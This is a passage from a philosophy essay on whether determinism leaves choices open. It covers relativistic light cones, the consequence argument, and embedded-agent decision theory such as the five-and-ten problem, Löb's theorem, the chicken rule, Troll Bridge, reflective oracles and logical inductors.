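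It does not make Katie's future nomically open, and Ismael concedes this for a Newtonian world. She writes that if the past is fixed in such a world, the future can be open only "in a merely epistemic sense", because the past and the deterministic laws entail it. She concedes too much, because her own account also supports openness in a deliberative sense. Her case for a stronger kind of openness depends on relativity, in which the events that could have influenced Katie before she chooses don't make up the complete state of the world.

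## Whether the past fixes a choice in relativistic physics

Ismael's concession applies only to Newtonian worlds. She argues that in relativistic physics, Katie's past does not fix her choice of breakfast, even if the laws are deterministic. Ismael made this argument in the 2019 paper on counterpredictive devices, where she denied that determinism implies a sufficient cause of a choice in the chooser's past. She applied the argument to free will in *Rethinking Time and Determinism* (2023).

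### "And nothing else exists"

Even in Newtonian physics, past events entail less than people tend to assume. Suppose someone lists everything that happens in a Newtonian world up to a fraction of a second before Katie reaches for the coffee. Ismael points out that this list and the laws don't yet entail that she takes it. The laws also permit a larger world, which contains every event on the list and something extra, such as a rock that is about to come through the kitchen window. Newton's physics has no speed limit, so a moment ago the rock could have been any distance away. (Newtonian gravity acts instantly at every distance, so the rock would already have disturbed the listed events a little. The example works cleanly only if all forces have a short range.)

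The list of facts entails the choice of coffee only if it includes the fact that nothing else exists, which philosophers call a totality fact. An embedded predictor could collect facts forever without learning this one, because facts about particular places never rule out the existence of something elsewhere. Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee a natural oracle, even in a Newtonian world.

Ismael adds that a totality fact, the fact that nothing else exists, isn't the kind of thing that causes anything. A determinist can agree, because determinism is about the complete state of the world, and a list of what exists doesn't describe that state without the totality fact. Katie also had no choice about whether the distant past contained an extra rock. Ismael calls the Newtonian case "somewhat equivocal", since the total state does determine the future.

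### Light cones

In relativity nothing travels faster than light, so only a limited region of spacetime can affect a given event. That region is the event's past light cone, and the region the event can affect is its future light cone. No signal can pass between the event and the remaining region, which physicists call its "elsewhere".

In special relativity with deterministic laws, a complete slice through the past light cone of Katie's choice is enough to fix the choice. Suppose it is eight o'clock and she will choose T seconds from now. At eight o'clock, the slice is a ball around her kitchen with radius

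R = cT,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second.

| Time until the choice | Radius of the ball at eight o'clock | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 300,000 km | More than three-quarters of the way to the Moon |
| 8 minutes 20 seconds | 150 million km | The distance from Earth to the Sun |
| 1 day | 26 billion km | About 173 times the distance from Earth to the Sun |

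Katie's own past light cone at eight o'clock includes only one point of this ball, the place where she is standing. On every earlier slice, it also leaves out part of the past light cone of her choice. At s seconds before eight, her cone has a radius of cs and the choice's cone has a radius of c(s + T), so the shell between them is cT thick, however large s is. For a choice a day away, the shell is 26 billion km thick, even on a slice from a thousand years ago.

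Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, illustrate this with a science fiction story by Larry Niven. The galaxy's core has exploded, and deadly radiation is heading for Earth at the speed of light. The sky looks normal because no warning can arrive before the radiation does. Nobody on Earth could predict the disaster, even with perfect knowledge of Earth's past light cone and the laws.

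### Events that have "already" happened

Relativity has no universal "now". Some observers would date any given event in Katie's elsewhere at eight o'clock before eight, and others would date it after. Ismael therefore rejects the view that the explosion has already happened and people on Earth merely don't know about it. She concludes that events in Katie's elsewhere have no objective place in Katie's past, and that the openness they create is more than ignorance. Full knowledge of everything in Katie's past light cone would still leave many futures that the laws allow.

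Other philosophers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from special relativity. Nicholas Maxwell argued that the theory is incompatible with a partly undetermined future. Stein replied in *On Relativity Theory and Openness of the Future* with an account of becoming designed to fit the theory.

Ismael is right about how things stand at eight o'clock. But she is mistaken when she writes that the events needed to fix a later event don't objectively happen before it. If these events help to fix Katie's choice, they lie in the past light cone of the choice, so all observers agree that they come before it, even though they have no definite order relative to eight o'clock.

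### Three kinds of determinism

Ismael distinguishes three theses that people often run together.

| Thesis | Definition |
|---|---|
| Local determinism | What an open system does is a function of its initial state and the influences that reach it from outside. |
| Laplacean determinism | The state of the universe along any complete slice through space fixes its whole future. |
| Causal determinism | Earlier events necessitate every event. |

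Local determinism implies Laplacean determinism, because the universe has no outside from which other influences could come. Ismael compares this with the conservation of energy. If no local exchange creates or destroys energy, the total stays the same, even though nothing keeps track of it. She holds that both theses are true in Newtonian mechanics and in electromagnetism on the spacetime of special relativity, but that causal determinism is false in these theories and follows from neither thesis.

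Whether causal determinism is true in special relativity depends on what "earlier events" means. All the events in the ball around Katie's kitchen come before her choice, and together they necessitate it, so in this sense causal determinism is true. It is false if the necessitating events must all lie in the past light cone of some earlier moment in Katie's life. A predictor needs them to lie there because it has to gather its data in one place before she chooses. An incompatibilist needs only that they come before the choice and are outside Katie's control.

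### Looking back from later

Rovelli accepts that nobody at a given place and time has enough information to predict the future with certainty, but finds the point redundant because so many more ordinary obstacles already prevent such predictions. He says many physicists are puzzled instead by the fact that data about a region of spacetime, perhaps gathered much later, may be compatible with only one outcome. For example, the year after Katie's breakfast, astronomers could in principle assemble a complete record of the ball around her kitchen at eight o'clock, and that record would be compatible only with her having coffee.

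Ismael agrees. She imagines that, at the moment of her death, she looks back over a slice of her past light cone from long before her birth. The events on that slice would fix everything she ever did. She denies that this undermines the openness she had beforehand. In her view, it would do so only if those events were "already" on their way to her, and relativity gives "already" no suitable meaning. She still calls it a puzzling fact that the slice fixes what she did.

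Her answer works against someone who says Katie's choice was settled at eight o'clock, but not against someone who looks at the choice itself, because the later record consists entirely of events that came before the choice and that Katie could never have affected.

### A sealed kitchen

Rovelli adds that if missing data alone explained openness, the puzzle would return inside a box with perfectly isolating walls. Suppose Katie's kitchen is 3 metres across and she will choose in one second. Light crosses the room in about 10 nanoseconds, so an ideal scanner outside could receive a complete record of the room almost at once, and the walls could then be sealed. By local determinism, her choice depends only on the state of the room and on what gets in. If nothing gets in, the recorded state fixes her choice, and a fast enough computer has nearly a full second to work it out.

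Ismael maintains, in reply to another commentator, that no real process is completely isolated, since a meteor might hit even a carefully shielded one. So the scan never strictly entails that Katie will choose coffee, but it can still support a very reliable forecast. If outside interference changes her choice on one morning in a million, the forecast is right on all the others. How much shielding the forecast needs depends on Katie. If her brain greatly magnifies small disturbances, a little stray heat might matter, but if she can't stand tea, the forecast can be reliable even with the window open.

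Many forecasts, like those Lloyd's wife made of his lunch, need neither a scan nor walls. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that people can make such forecasts of their own decisions because one process in the mind can predict another without affecting it.

The sealed kitchen also shows that Ismael's argument differs from the paradox of predictability. If the kitchen contains a two-light box and a predictor that must press its buttons, the predictor fails as before, even though no relevant fact lies in the elsewhere. Light cones explain why determinism doesn't guarantee an embedded predictor the data it needs, but a predictor that has all the data can still fail because of defiance.

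Rovelli's other example is a suitable closed universe, whose space is finite. Manchak (2008), in *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, proves that an observer may predict her own future only in a closed universe, and doubts whether she can do so even there. Ismael uses a related theorem of Manchak's to argue that closed universes are no exception to her claim. The events in an observer's past light cone fit into possible universes with different overall shapes, so she can't infer from them that hers is closed. McCoy (2017), in *Prediction in General Relativity*, objects that arguments of this type rely on an implausible account of prediction. For example, a scientist predicting an eclipse doesn't usually have to rule out every other universe compatible with her data.

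The difference between certainty and reliability also matters for the manipulation argument against compatibilism. The argument usually starts with a case in which someone arranges a person's circumstances so that she is bound to make a particular choice. Incompatibilists argue that she isn't free, and that anyone in a deterministic world is in a relevantly similar position. *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* replies that such cases require perfect prediction, which the "light-cone limit" rules out in our world. At most, the argument would show that some deterministic worlds with other laws contain no free agents. But a manipulator who succeeded 999,999 times in a million would seem to threaten freedom about as much as one who never failed.

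### What happens to the consequence argument

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that no agent with a location could predict the future perfectly, but leave it open whether this makes anyone free. They also doubt that this limit explains why the future feels open. People have never been able to collect and process even the data inside their past light cones, so the future would presumably feel just as open if perfect prediction were possible in principle. Ismael agrees that relativity isn't enough for freedom. She says she used it only against the view that the past fixes the future and people simply don't know how.

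In *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, Ismael claims that relativity defeats the simplest version of the threat to free will, which says that the past is fixed and the laws therefore fix the future too. She considers John Martin Fischer's requirement that a person is able to do something at time t only if the person does it at t in some possible world with the same laws and the same past relative to t. Ismael says that people in a relativistic world meet this requirement, because the past light cone of the moment of choice is compatible with many different later actions.

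But the requirement concerns the past relative to the time of the action, and Ismael's argument depends on the time between considering a choice and acting on it. If Katie considers her breakfast at 8:00 and has coffee at 8:01, the relevant past light cone is that of 8:01, which is compatible only with coffee.

Van Inwagen's formal version still works for the same reason. Let H describe a slice of the past light cone of Katie's choice from before any agents existed. H and the laws entail the choice, and nobody ever had a choice about H, so every step still holds. Ismael might object that part of this slice isn't yet fixed for Katie at eight o'clock. But Ismael explains "fixed" both as lying in the causal past and as being impervious to action, and events in the elsewhere are fixed only in the second sense. The argument requires only that Katie can't affect these events, even though they lie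 outside her causal past.

Ismael anticipates the reply that Katie controls neither her past light cone nor the influences that will reach her later. She answers that these influences don't determine behaviour by themselves, because Katie's brain regulates their effect when she deliberates. This is a good description of deliberative openness. But the state of her brain at eight o'clock has causes too. Ismael calls her argument "a ground-clearing exercise" and says that deciding how far a person is responsible for that state is a task for philosophy, not physics.

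Relativity does give Katie a strange kind of nomic openness at eight o'clock, if "the past" means her past light cone. Suppose that in another possible world her past light cone at eight is exactly the same, but she has tea at 8:01 instead of coffee. As the shells show, a year earlier the two worlds could differ only at places at least a light-year away. Whatever makes the difference must therefore have travelled at almost the speed of light to reach her by 8:01. Perhaps the flash of an exploding star distracts her. She has tea because something different reached her from space. Otherwise, the same deliberation would have led to coffee.

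## A program that proves theorems about its own choice

In relativistic physics, Katie lacks data because light from distant places hasn't reached her yet, but a program in a simulated world can have all the data. It can use its own source code, by the recursion theorem, and its programmer can give it the source code of the world it runs in. Everything it will do follows logically from these two texts, so it seems the program could deduce its own choice, which would leave it with nothing to decide.

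### Mechanisms that compare options

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that a deterministic machine could have a basic kind of free will. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002) divides the machine's decision process into two parts. The first works out the available actions and their consequences, and the second selects the action with the preferred consequences. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can do A1 and have $2 million or do A2 and have $1 million. The theory that lists these results is non-deterministic because it leaves open which action John performs, but a deterministic process can still use it as a tool. With the added rule that John does whatever makes him richer, the theory implies that he does A1.

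By this standard a chess program has free will because it compares the consequences of its moves, but a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly probably doesn't. Behaviour alone can't settle whether something has free will, since a programmer could replace a tic-tac-toe program with a table that lists a move for every position. McCarthy denies that the table has free will because it would produce the same moves without comparing their consequences.

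McCarthy (2000) had earlier summed up the idea as "I can, but I won't". To find out what one part of a machine can do, he imagines cutting its output wires and sending other signals along them. Suppose one component moves a counter from 0 to 2 by sending it the number 2. If the signal had been 1, the counter would have moved to 1. The component can therefore put the counter at 1, but it won't. Superhuman Martians could calculate a chess program's next move from its electronics. The program has not done this calculation when it starts comparing moves, so McCarthy thinks it appropriate for the program to treat them all as possible.

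The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls people and other systems that choose in this way "choice machines". In his book *Good and Real* (2006; quoted in Clark's review), he thinks a deterministic machine makes choices even though the outcome was already settled, just as a turning motor exerts force even though its outcome was settled too.

Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* describes an agent in a simulated world with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent works out that it would fall if it moved towards the cliff, so it moves towards the fruit. Given its program, it was never going to fall, but its reasoning about the fall ensured this. Drescher said he had no formal theory of what "would" means in such reasoning. Without one, a program that can prove theorems about itself may make a very bad choice.

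### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of their environment, illustrate this with a very easy choice. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. In outline, the code is:

```
def universe():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    if agent() == 5:
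        return 5

def agent():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if agent() == 5 then universe() == x, and
         if agent() == 10 then universe() == y"
    if a proof turns up with x > y:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The values x and y can be 0, 5 or 10, and the search stops after a fixed time. The program takes 10 unless it finds a proof that taking 5 yields more. If the search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes 5, even though the design looks safe.

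The trouble comes from the meaning of "if" in logic. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so a false A makes the sentence true whatever B is. Suppose the program takes 5. Then "if it takes 10, it gets 0" is true, and so is "if it takes 10, it gets a million". Anyone who can prove that the program takes 5 can therefore prove that if it takes 10, it gets 0.

A proof of that sentence would in turn make the program take 5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that such a proof exists, even though the circularity seems harmless because the program would have no reason to take 5 until it had proved that it does.

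### Löb's theorem

We might expect a trustworthy proof system to be able to prove, for every sentence P, that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't do this. It can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only for those sentences P that it can prove anyway. Writing □P for "P has a proof", the theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

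The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text. L is the sentence "If L has a proof, then P." Assume that the system proves □P → P.

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. From L and the fact that L has a proof, the system can prove P.
3. By the assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So P is true.
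4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if L has a proof, then P. This is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, P follows by step 4.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's theorem that no such system can prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that no contradiction has a proof. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove the contradiction.

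### Why the program takes 5

Let S be the sentence "If the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose S has a proof, and the search is long enough to find it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the program takes 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take 10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The system can establish this from the source code alone.
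6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
7. The program finds the proof and takes 5.

Strictly, a search with a time limit needs a version of Löb's theorem about proofs of limited length. Critch (2016) proved one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

Every step of the proof is valid and S is true, but S is useless as advice. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious". Further thought doesn't help the program, because its own action keeps S true.

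S resembles the self-fulfilling forecasts that MacKay's scientist could give the suggestible Katie. The scientist could choose between two such forecasts, but the program's case leaves no such choice, because it is a mathematical fact that S has a proof.

Searching for short proofs first fixes this problem in the simplest case, where the proof that choosing 10 pays 10 dollars is very short. But Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows how the search can still fail. If the world carries out a long calculation before it pays out the 10 dollars, a proof of the true payoff has to include that calculation. The spurious proof can omit it, so it may be shorter.

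Another proposal is to make the program slightly uncertain about its own action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged program would do other harmful things too. If it always goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about where the right path leads.

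### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different solution, which people call "playing chicken with the universe". If the program finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published the rule together with a proof that it works. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends acting on the policy one would have committed to in advance.) Slepnev's program can consult an imaginary device, a halting oracle, that always answers correctly whether a sentence has a proof. It follows three instructions:

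1. If the system proves that you don't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the system proves you get if you take it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the proof system is sound, meaning everything it proves is true. If it proved "the program doesn't take 10", the first instruction would make the program take 10, and the system would have proved something false. So it can't prove that statement, and for the same reason it can't prove "the program doesn't take 5". It also can't prove "the program takes 10", because "the program doesn't take 5" would follow. The program therefore can't learn its choice by proof before it acts, and the first instruction never applies.

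The instruction still rules out spurious proofs. The system can prove from the world's code that taking 10 yields 10. If it could also prove that taking 10 yields 0, it could prove that the program doesn't take 10, which is impossible. The program therefore finds only the true payoffs and takes 10.

This argument shows what the program will do, but the program can't go through the argument itself. In Slepnev's words, determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". The argument assumes that the system is sound, and by Gödel's theorem a sound system can't even prove that it is consistent.

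An outside predictor can read the same code, trust the proof system and calculate that the program will take 10. Another program in the same world can do this too, if its proof system assumes that the first one is sound. The chicken rule thus creates epistemic openness only relative to the program's own proof system, and it creates no nomic openness. The code still entails the choice, and the program has no choice about its code, so the consequence argument applies to it as it does to Katie.

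In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) examined programs that have no separate chicken rule but use an oracle to test possible payoffs in a fixed order. For each action, such a program stores the first payoff it can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that tests 5 first for the smaller bill and 0 first for the larger one takes the smaller bill, while a program that tests 10 first for both takes the larger.

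Testing the highest possible payoff first has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the system proved that the program doesn't take an action, it could also prove that the action pays the maximum, and the program would have a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen proved that for programs of this kind, no other order guarantees the best action in every world.

### A guarantee by design

MacKay's argument had a gap, because Katie might have porridge whether or not she believed the forecast. The chicken rule closes this gap for the program. Suppose a programmer works out that the program will take 10 and adds "the program takes 10" to the axioms of its proof system. The system can now prove that the program doesn't take 5, so the chicken rule makes the program take 5. If the programmer adds "the program takes 5" instead, it takes 10. The program responds to a forecast among its axioms as the two-light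 box responds to a press of a button.

MacKay thought that logical indeterminacy applied to any free choice and followed from the nature of belief. The program's guarantee exists because someone wrote the rule into it, and it covers only what one system can prove. If the programmer told the program that the forecast was probably true, without adding it to the axioms, the rule would not apply. The program could then have good evidence that it will take 10 and still take 10.

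Ismael and Nesov both rely on the ability to act against a prediction. But Ismael's agents can know what they will do, as Katie does with her habitual coffee. The program needs the rule because proving its choice could corrupt its estimate of what the other choice would yield. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying that the program seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and says it is unclear whether a program able to rewrite itself would keep the rule.

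Some programs can prove what they will do and then do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Math for AI safety* describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will. Suppose two FairBots play each other. If their proof system can prove that both cooperate, each finds a proof that the other will, so both cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do.

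If the two programs are exact copies in the same position, each can apply what it proves about the other to itself. Before acting, each then has a proof of what it will choose, and that proof leads it to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify this kind of cooperation for programs with a limited search. It also settled several open problems about such programs and refuted an example in the earlier literature.

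So an agent that knows its source code can still choose even if it already knows what it will choose, depending on how it evaluates its options. FairBot never calculates what it would get by defecting, so a proof that it cooperates can't lead it to a false conclusion about that payoff.

A predictor may also reveal its prediction to a program whose code it can read. Some programs would defy the prediction, like the two-light box, and others would fulfil it, like the suggestible Katie. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can choose the pattern of responses that benefits it, so a programmer can decide in advance which predictions a program should defy.

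### When the search has a limit

No ordinary computer has a halting oracle, so a real program has to stop searching at some point. Suppose it considers only proofs of up to a million symbols. The chicken rule then guarantees only that no proof within this limit shows that the program won't take a particular action.

A longer proof does exist, because the whole search is a finite calculation that can be written out step by step in the proof system until it reaches the program's answer. The program doesn't find this proof because it is too long, but another program with a higher limit could find it using the same proof system. The obstacle is therefore time, as it was for Lloyd's deciders with a deadline.

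The search for the chicken rule must allow longer proofs than the search for payoffs, or the program may accept a spurious payoff. This is because a proof of "the program doesn't take 10" that combines the proofs of a true payoff and a spurious one is longer than either of them. Slepnev objected to a fixed limit on proof length because it is a "magic constant" that the programmer has to choose and can't derive from the problem.

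### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the chicken rule can itself make a program choose badly. A program gets 10 for crossing a bridge over a river and 0 for wading through the water instead. If the program crosses the bridge for a bad reason, a troll blows it up and the program gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses it and the program's proof system is inconsistent.

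Suppose the program crosses if it finds a proof of "If the program crosses, it gets 10", and otherwise takes the stream. The chicken rule is already built in, because if the system proved "The program doesn't cross", it could also prove that sentence, and the program would cross. Let B be the sentence "If the program crosses, it gets −10." The system can reason as follows.

1. Suppose B has a proof, and suppose the program crosses.
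2. It crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10.
3. The system has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it can prove that the program doesn't cross.
4. But it can also check the proof that the program found, and so prove that the program does cross. The system is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the program gets −10.
6. So if B has a proof, B is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove B.

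If the system is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, because then the program would cross and the system would be inconsistent. The program therefore takes the stream, although the troll would never have touched the bridge. B is true only because the program doesn't cross.

Refusing to cross is partly justified for a program that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its system is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the program also proves that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Demski finds this troubling because it seems to make the consistency of arithmetic depend on whether the program crosses.

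The same thing happens to a program that weighs probabilities, if it gives every theorem a probability of 1 and takes any action that has a probability of 0. If the program crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0, the troll blows up the bridge. The program would take the stream even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing still earned it 10, because it has proved that the bridge would explode if it crossed and so gives no weight to a safe crossing.

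A reader of *Troll Bridge* replied that the reasoning looks sane. If the program crossed, it would have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that its own system is consistent, but only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski answered with the example of a chess player considering an unusual move. She has to work out where the move leads before she can call it insane. If she assumes from the start that only an insane player would make it, she may reject a good move merely because she wasn't going to make it.

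Demski's answer seems right when the program can weigh risks, since the program then gives up 10 points to avoid a trivial loss. But the answer doesn't provide a better rule. A program without the chicken rule is vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common than troll bridges.

### What the other choice would bring

Even when the chicken rule works, it doesn't define what "would" means. After the program has taken 10, the sentences "if it takes 5, it gets 5" and "if it takes 5, it gets a million" are both true, since it doesn't take 5. This doesn't cause the program to choose wrongly, because it can prove only one of them and uses what it can prove as a substitute for what would happen.

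A program can choose badly even when what it is told about its actions is true. A comment on Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) describes a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An adviser tells a program, with 99% confidence in each statement, that it will get 1 if it takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The program takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements turn out to be true, the first because the program didn't take action 1.

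An outside observer can easily say what would have happened if the program had taken the other bill. Demski and Garrabrant explain that anyone who describes the problem has already separated the program from the rest of the world, and can put another program in its place. McCarthy did much the same when he cut a component's wires. But the program can't observe where it ends and the world begins, which matters when the world also contains a copy of it.

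Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A predictor runs a copy of the program's code and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if the copy takes only that box. The program then either takes the opaque box alone or takes it along with a transparent box that contains $1,000. If we change only the program's final choice, the contents of the opaque box stay the same, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. But Slepnev's program proves from the world's code that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one. Drescher also recommends taking one box, and he notes that the opaque box must hide the prediction because otherwise the predictor would have to predict the effects of its own prediction.

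*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* considers the idea that a program's source code depends on its policy, so that if the program had had a different policy, it would have had different source code. A policy is the set of actions the program would take in response to every possible series of observations. Lewis similarly accepted that if Katie had made tea, either the past or the laws would have been different. As in Lewis's case, this doesn't mean the program can change its code by choosing.

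People rarely have trouble choosing between the two bills. Someone who knows that she will take the 10 dollars may think that she would have to be blind to take the 5. That is an odd prediction, but she still sees that 5 dollars is less than 10, and she takes the 10. A formal reasoner can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the 10, and then take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant infer from this difference that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand.

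## Artificial agents that predict themselves with probabilities

A program that follows the chicken rule chooses well only because it can't prove what it will do. But an agent can assign a probability to its own action without a proof, as Katie does when she puts the chance of coffee at 90%. An artificial agent that does this can make correct predictions even about a program that acts contrary to every definite prediction. An agent that uses probabilities needs a way to evaluate actions it is certain it won't take.

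### A coin toss at the threshold

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each can correctly predict the other's move from its source code. If the first is going to show heads, the second will show tails, but the first would have predicted that and shown tails too, so no pair of definite moves is consistent. Game theorists avoid the problem by letting each player choose at random, but they treat players as special objects, separate from the rest of the world.

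Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted the players to be ordinary programs in the world. They imagined a device, a reflective oracle, that any program can ask whether the chance that some program outputs 1 is greater than a threshold p. The question may even concern a program that consults the oracle itself. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the chance is greater than p, it answers yes.
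- If the chance is less than p, it answers no.
- If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random, with a new toss of a (possibly biased) coin each time.

This program asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

```
def opposite():
    if oracle(opposite, 0.5) == "yes":
        return 0
    return 1
```

Let q be the chance that the oracle answers yes. The program outputs 1 when the answer is no, so its chance of outputting 1 is 1 − q.

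1. Suppose 1 − q is more than ½. The oracle must then always answer yes, so q = 1, and the program never outputs 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is less than ½. The oracle must then always answer no, so q = 0, and the program always outputs 1. This is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q = ½. The oracle tosses a fair coin, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

If the threshold is 0.8, the same reasoning gives a program that outputs 1 in 80% of cases, because the oracle answers yes in 20%. A suggestible program, which outputs 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, has three consistent solutions. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin.

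Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that follows the rules for all such programs at once, as long as each program is certain to stop and output 0 or 1. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which applies because the oracle can give either answer with any probability at the threshold. Otherwise, the response would jump at that point, as it did for the government that ordered social distancing.

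However, the oracle's answers are no longer deterministic. It correctly gives `opposite` a 50% chance of outputting 1, but it can't predict the next output. If a second program queries the oracle, its answer depends on a separate, independent coin toss. Someone facing the two-light box could similarly toss a coin to decide which button to press. She could correctly predict a 50% chance of the green light, but every button she pressed would still be the wrong one.

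The output of `opposite` is nomically open, but only because the definition of the oracle includes chance. This chance gives the program no more control over what it does, just as MacKay thought an undetermined event in the brain would not help a person control her decision.

### Letting the answer make the choice

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the values of their results, on a scale from 0 to 1. The programmer writes an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with a chance of

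(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

which is greater than ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks whether this chance is greater than ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If action 1 takes a ten-dollar bill worth 1 and action 0 takes a five-dollar bill worth 0.5, the chance is 0.75, so the agent takes the ten.

This agent doesn't learn its choice before making it, because the oracle's answer determines the choice. It also avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but only because the programmer has given it a description of what each action would cause. Fallenstein and colleagues assume this description and don't derive it from the world's code.

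When several of these agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play, much as whoever put Goldman's book on the shelf influenced how his life went.

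### A market that prices its own prices

No ordinary computer can be a reflective oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that an ordinary computer could run, though far too slowly to be useful. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might think there is a 10% chance that it is 7. She could remove this uncertainty by thinking longer, without observing anything new.

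The algorithm, called a logical inductor, works like a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the sentence's probability. Simple programs trade the shares and can profit from any pattern they find in the prices. The algorithm must set prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

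Because the prices are the results of a calculation, there are also sentences about them. Consider one that refers to itself:

> The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents.

Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own market price on a given day is below 80 cents. If the price that day is 60 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy, which raises the price. If it is 90 cents, the sentence is false and they should sell, which lowers the price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on the given day approaches 80 cents for later and later choices of day. They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will be less than 80% confident in this very claim. High confidence at that time would make the claim false, and low confidence would make it true.

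Each day, the price is either below 80 cents or not, so the sentence is either true or false. Over many days, the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%, and no efficient trader can find a pattern to exploit. But the algorithm uses no randomness, so anyone with enough time can calculate the price precisely enough to see whether the sentence is true. The uncertainty is therefore purely epistemic, unlike with `opposite`.

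The method works only because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Suppose a trader could buy a full share of such a sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price. There might then be no price at which the market balanced, for the same reason that the two-light box has no correct button.

Logical inductors also learn to describe their own beliefs. If a pattern in their prices has a short enough description, such as "this price is above 70 cents every day", they come to assign it high probability if it is true and low probability if it is false, with an error that shrinks towards zero. This is a long-run guarantee and doesn't cover any particular sentence on a particular day.

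### Actions with probability zero

Garrabrant and colleagues don't present the logical inductor as a way of making decisions. To use its probabilities for that purpose, an agent might calculate the expected value of each action on the assumption that it takes that action. The probability of a result r given an action a is

P(r given a) = P(r and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take a, both numbers on the right are zero, and the fraction is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant call this a divide-by-zero error. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the same problem for an agent that evaluates whole policies, since the agent follows only one of them.

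Replacing an undefined value with an arbitrary number can be harmful. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the five-dollar bill and is programmed to treat undefined values as 0. It values the ten-dollar bill at 0 and takes the five, so its prediction was correct. This is the same mistake as in the five-and-ten problem, but here it doesn't depend on a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee that a logical inductor would do better, because its probabilities conditional on a sentence it has seen refuted may be unreliable.

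An agent would avoid the error if it conformed to Levi's weak version of the crowding-out thesis, on which a person who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. Designers often meet this condition by making the agent occasionally act at random. Suppose that 2% of the time an agent picks between two actions by tossing a coin, and otherwise it takes the one it prefers. It will take its preferred action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Neither action has probability 0, so the agent gathers evidence about both.

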